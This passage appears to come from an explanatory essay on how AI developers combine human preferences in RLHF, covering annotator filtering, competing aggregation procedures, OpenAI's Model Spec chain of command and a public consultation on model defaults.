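The first row already affects results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Someone still has to decide how strict such a filter should be, especially because the measure of inconsistency is open to doubt.

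Researchers who favour a particular procedure differ mainly over which risks they most want to avoid. Chakraborty and colleagues worry that majorities will override minorities, so they protect the worst-off group. Movva and colleagues worry about unsafe or polarising preferences, so they let the developer choose which features to correct and which to personalise. Blair and colleagues favour learning each person's preferences separately and then combining them openly, so that others can see and dispute the trade-offs. Freedman's juries would also make the combination explicit, through a voting rule.

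In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore prefers a chain of command in which users direct the model within limits set by developers and OpenAI. This does restrain the company's influence over individual answers. But OpenAI still writes the limits and the defaults, and most users probably never change a default, so the company decides a good deal about contested topics either way.

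Public consultation is one way to give such defaults more legitimacy. OpenAI asked people to rank responses and compared their rankings with those of a model that applied the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI can use the survey to find where its rules differ from respondents' views. But even a larger survey would not settle whether the company should then change the rules, let each user choose, or keep them against the majority's wishes.
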